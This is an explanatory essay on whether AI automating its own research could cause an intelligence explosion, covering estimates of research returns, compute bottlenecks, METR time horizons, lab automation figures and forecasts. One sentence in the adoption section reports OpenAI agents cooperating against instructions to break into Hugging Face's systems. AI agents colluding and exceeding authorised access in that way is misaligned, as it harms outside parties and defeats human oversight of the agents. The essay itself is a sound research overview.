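Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency and research effort both triple in a year, *r* is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

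| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

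Four of the five central values are above 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range that lies entirely above it.

Much of this estimate is judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from a value of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because the number of computers would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new sizes of machine to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns usually get worse over time. A different opinion about any of these steps could move the result across the threshold.

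*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's values. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculated that if AI did all the research, *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

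Tadepalli objects that a single *r* treats researchers as interchangeable. The usual model implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *efficiency*, which is how much research a computer does on the tasks AI can handle, from *capability*, which is the share of research tasks AI can handle.

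An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same computers over more tasks. The value of 1.07 in the table is for efficiency. Tadepalli's main estimate for capability is 3.45, though his range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both values were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure only counts combinations of inputs drawn from the published evidence and is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

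His capability estimate also has a weakness. His calculation of how much research AI can do depends on how long research tasks usually take. For his main estimate, he used 96 tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR chose these tasks to test AI, and they may not resemble the mix of work in a laboratory.

### Computers, experiments and people

The models also leave out obstacles that could stop the feedback even if *r* is above 1. The most disputed is limited computing power. By one estimate, about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. If a million automated researchers had to share the same computers, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

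Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their main model, researchers were a good substitute for computing power, so a shortage would not stop an intelligence explosion. But they found that this result depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they must test each idea at the size of the newest models, computing power may remain a bottleneck.

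Training a single large model can also take three months or more, and people have already collected much of the useful text on the internet. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so these delays could shrink as software improves. That is plausible, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has direct evidence of how far such workarounds can go.

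Feedback can also produce a short spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a much more capable AI can at most double its speed. Further progress would depend on improvements that are harder to find and check, such as a new design for the whole system.

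*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, people will get plenty of apples at first but then have to climb for the rest. Several well-known researchers have said that AI agents still contribute only low-hanging fruit.

### What AI now does in the laboratories

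METR tracks the ability of AI systems with a measure called the *time horizon*. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The tasks are mostly in software and research. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

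METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A feedback loop would shorten doubling times in this way. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts of AI's software ability made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. By May, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tests contain too few long tasks.

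The earlier figures are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that changing the set of tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which made progress look a quarter faster.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI doing research may not be the cause. AI companies have been more than doubling their staff every year, and their computing power has grown even faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing. On this view, the acceleration was a one-time gain from moving money into a method that companies had neglected.

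More direct evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. For a broader measure published in September, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far Claude had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work Claude did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

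This is a steep rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check the result. The effect on speed may also be smaller than the percentage suggests. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, for example, that Claude produces code so quickly that human reviewers have become the bottleneck.

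OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours. Such a system speeds up human researchers' work, but it does not allow AI to improve itself without them.

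OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. A company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows that the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR has assumed for a skilled engineer, $600 would pay for four hours of human work. But the chart doesn't measure what the company gets in return for this spending.

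### Has there been a spike?

If AI were already sharply speeding up its own development, the newest systems should be improving faster than their predecessors did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many test results into one capabilities index. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at a steady 14 to 15 points a year. Before that, the index rose about half as fast, so progress sped up once but has not kept speeding up.

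Steady progress can still be fast. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gain of 15 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, or to an equivalent improvement in algorithms. Companies have kept up this pace by rapidly increasing their budgets, much as chip makers kept Moore's law going by hiring more and more researchers.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on abilities and risks that it published with the model in September, finds no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. This finding is compatible with a smaller speed-up, but both it and Epoch's index are hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's claim in July that the singularity had arrived.

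Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent needed. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach that level.

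The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, Joel Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive.

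The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the threshold is higher.

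In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the co-authors called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. They expect that the benefit of each extra point is growing. Chan and colleagues likewise concluded that AI had not reached the threshold but was probably approaching it.

AI agents have had mixed results when given whole research projects. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a test in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, though two papers are a very small sample. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, an automated system that came up with its own ideas,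 ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop.

METR tried a task with a clearer measure of success, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models continue from a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent, but the models made only small contributions.

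Contests like this suit AI because they are easy to score, but the easy improvements in this one had already been made. The result fits the apple-picking model. On some research decisions, though, AI already does better than people. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview's choices of what to do next in a research project with those of its own staff, and the model's choice was better 64 per cent of the time.

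The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures Anthropic considers possible. Progress may stall because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, AI may keep making researchers more productive under human direction, or AI may take over its own development entirely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of the curves flattening. This is a weak reason, since an S-curve looks exponential at first. A self-sustaining acceleration that began at *r* = 1.2 would be just as hard to recognise in its first year.

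### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Even a rapid acceleration in AI research might change little outside AI companies for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve AI from the broad ones that businesses and households would pay for. AI can practise programming and mathematics by trying things and immediately checking whether they work, but it cannot practise nursing or negotiating a contract this way. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so they could improve very quickly while the broad ones lag.

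Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. It may transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions adapt. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process in which people adopt those products and change how they work. They argue that fast progress in the laboratory speeds up only the invention of new methods.

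Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when firms rearranged whole factories around the production line and trained workers for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

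Business surveys mostly support them so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 per cent.

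The same gap appears in software, where AI is strongest. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was only one limit on how much useful software people got. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also reports that Claude's success rate among ordinary users falls as tasks get longer, as in METR's tests.

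The comparison with electricity has limits. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories themselves, but an AI system that worked as well as a skilled employee could do much of the reorganising. AI companies also adopted coding agents within about two years, rather than forty, because their work was already digital and easy to check. Offices that work mainly with documents may follow sooner than hospitals or building sites.

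AI can also affect people who have not adopted it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing about 1,200 of its agents on computer security, the agents cooperated against instructions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues argue that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Slow adoption therefore delays many of the benefits of AI more reliably than the dangers.

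### When experts expect human-level AI

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events. The forecast that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in his newsletter concerns only whether AI could build its own successor. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record, about a much more demanding event, in which AI outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Metaculus has two questions that list particular tests a system must pass.

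| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, September | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Perhaps by mid-2028 |
| Clark, May | AI can build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring | AI outperforms most professionals | 2047 |
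| Expert panel, spring | AI outperforms most professionals | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians that assume the event happens before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. Clark may be overestimating it, since he works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, though he also has information that outsiders lack.

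In August 2025 METR reported an earlier pilot survey that dealt directly with acceleration. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert's estimate was 20 per cent and the median superforecaster's was 8 per cent. The participants answered before most of the advances of 2026, so their estimates may be out of date.

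Clark's date and the panel's could both be right. If AI's narrow abilities improved much faster than its broad ones, a system might build its own successor in 2028, and later systems might still be unable to replace most doctors or lawyers twenty years after that. The dates are much harder to reconcile if systems that get better at AI research soon get better at everything else.
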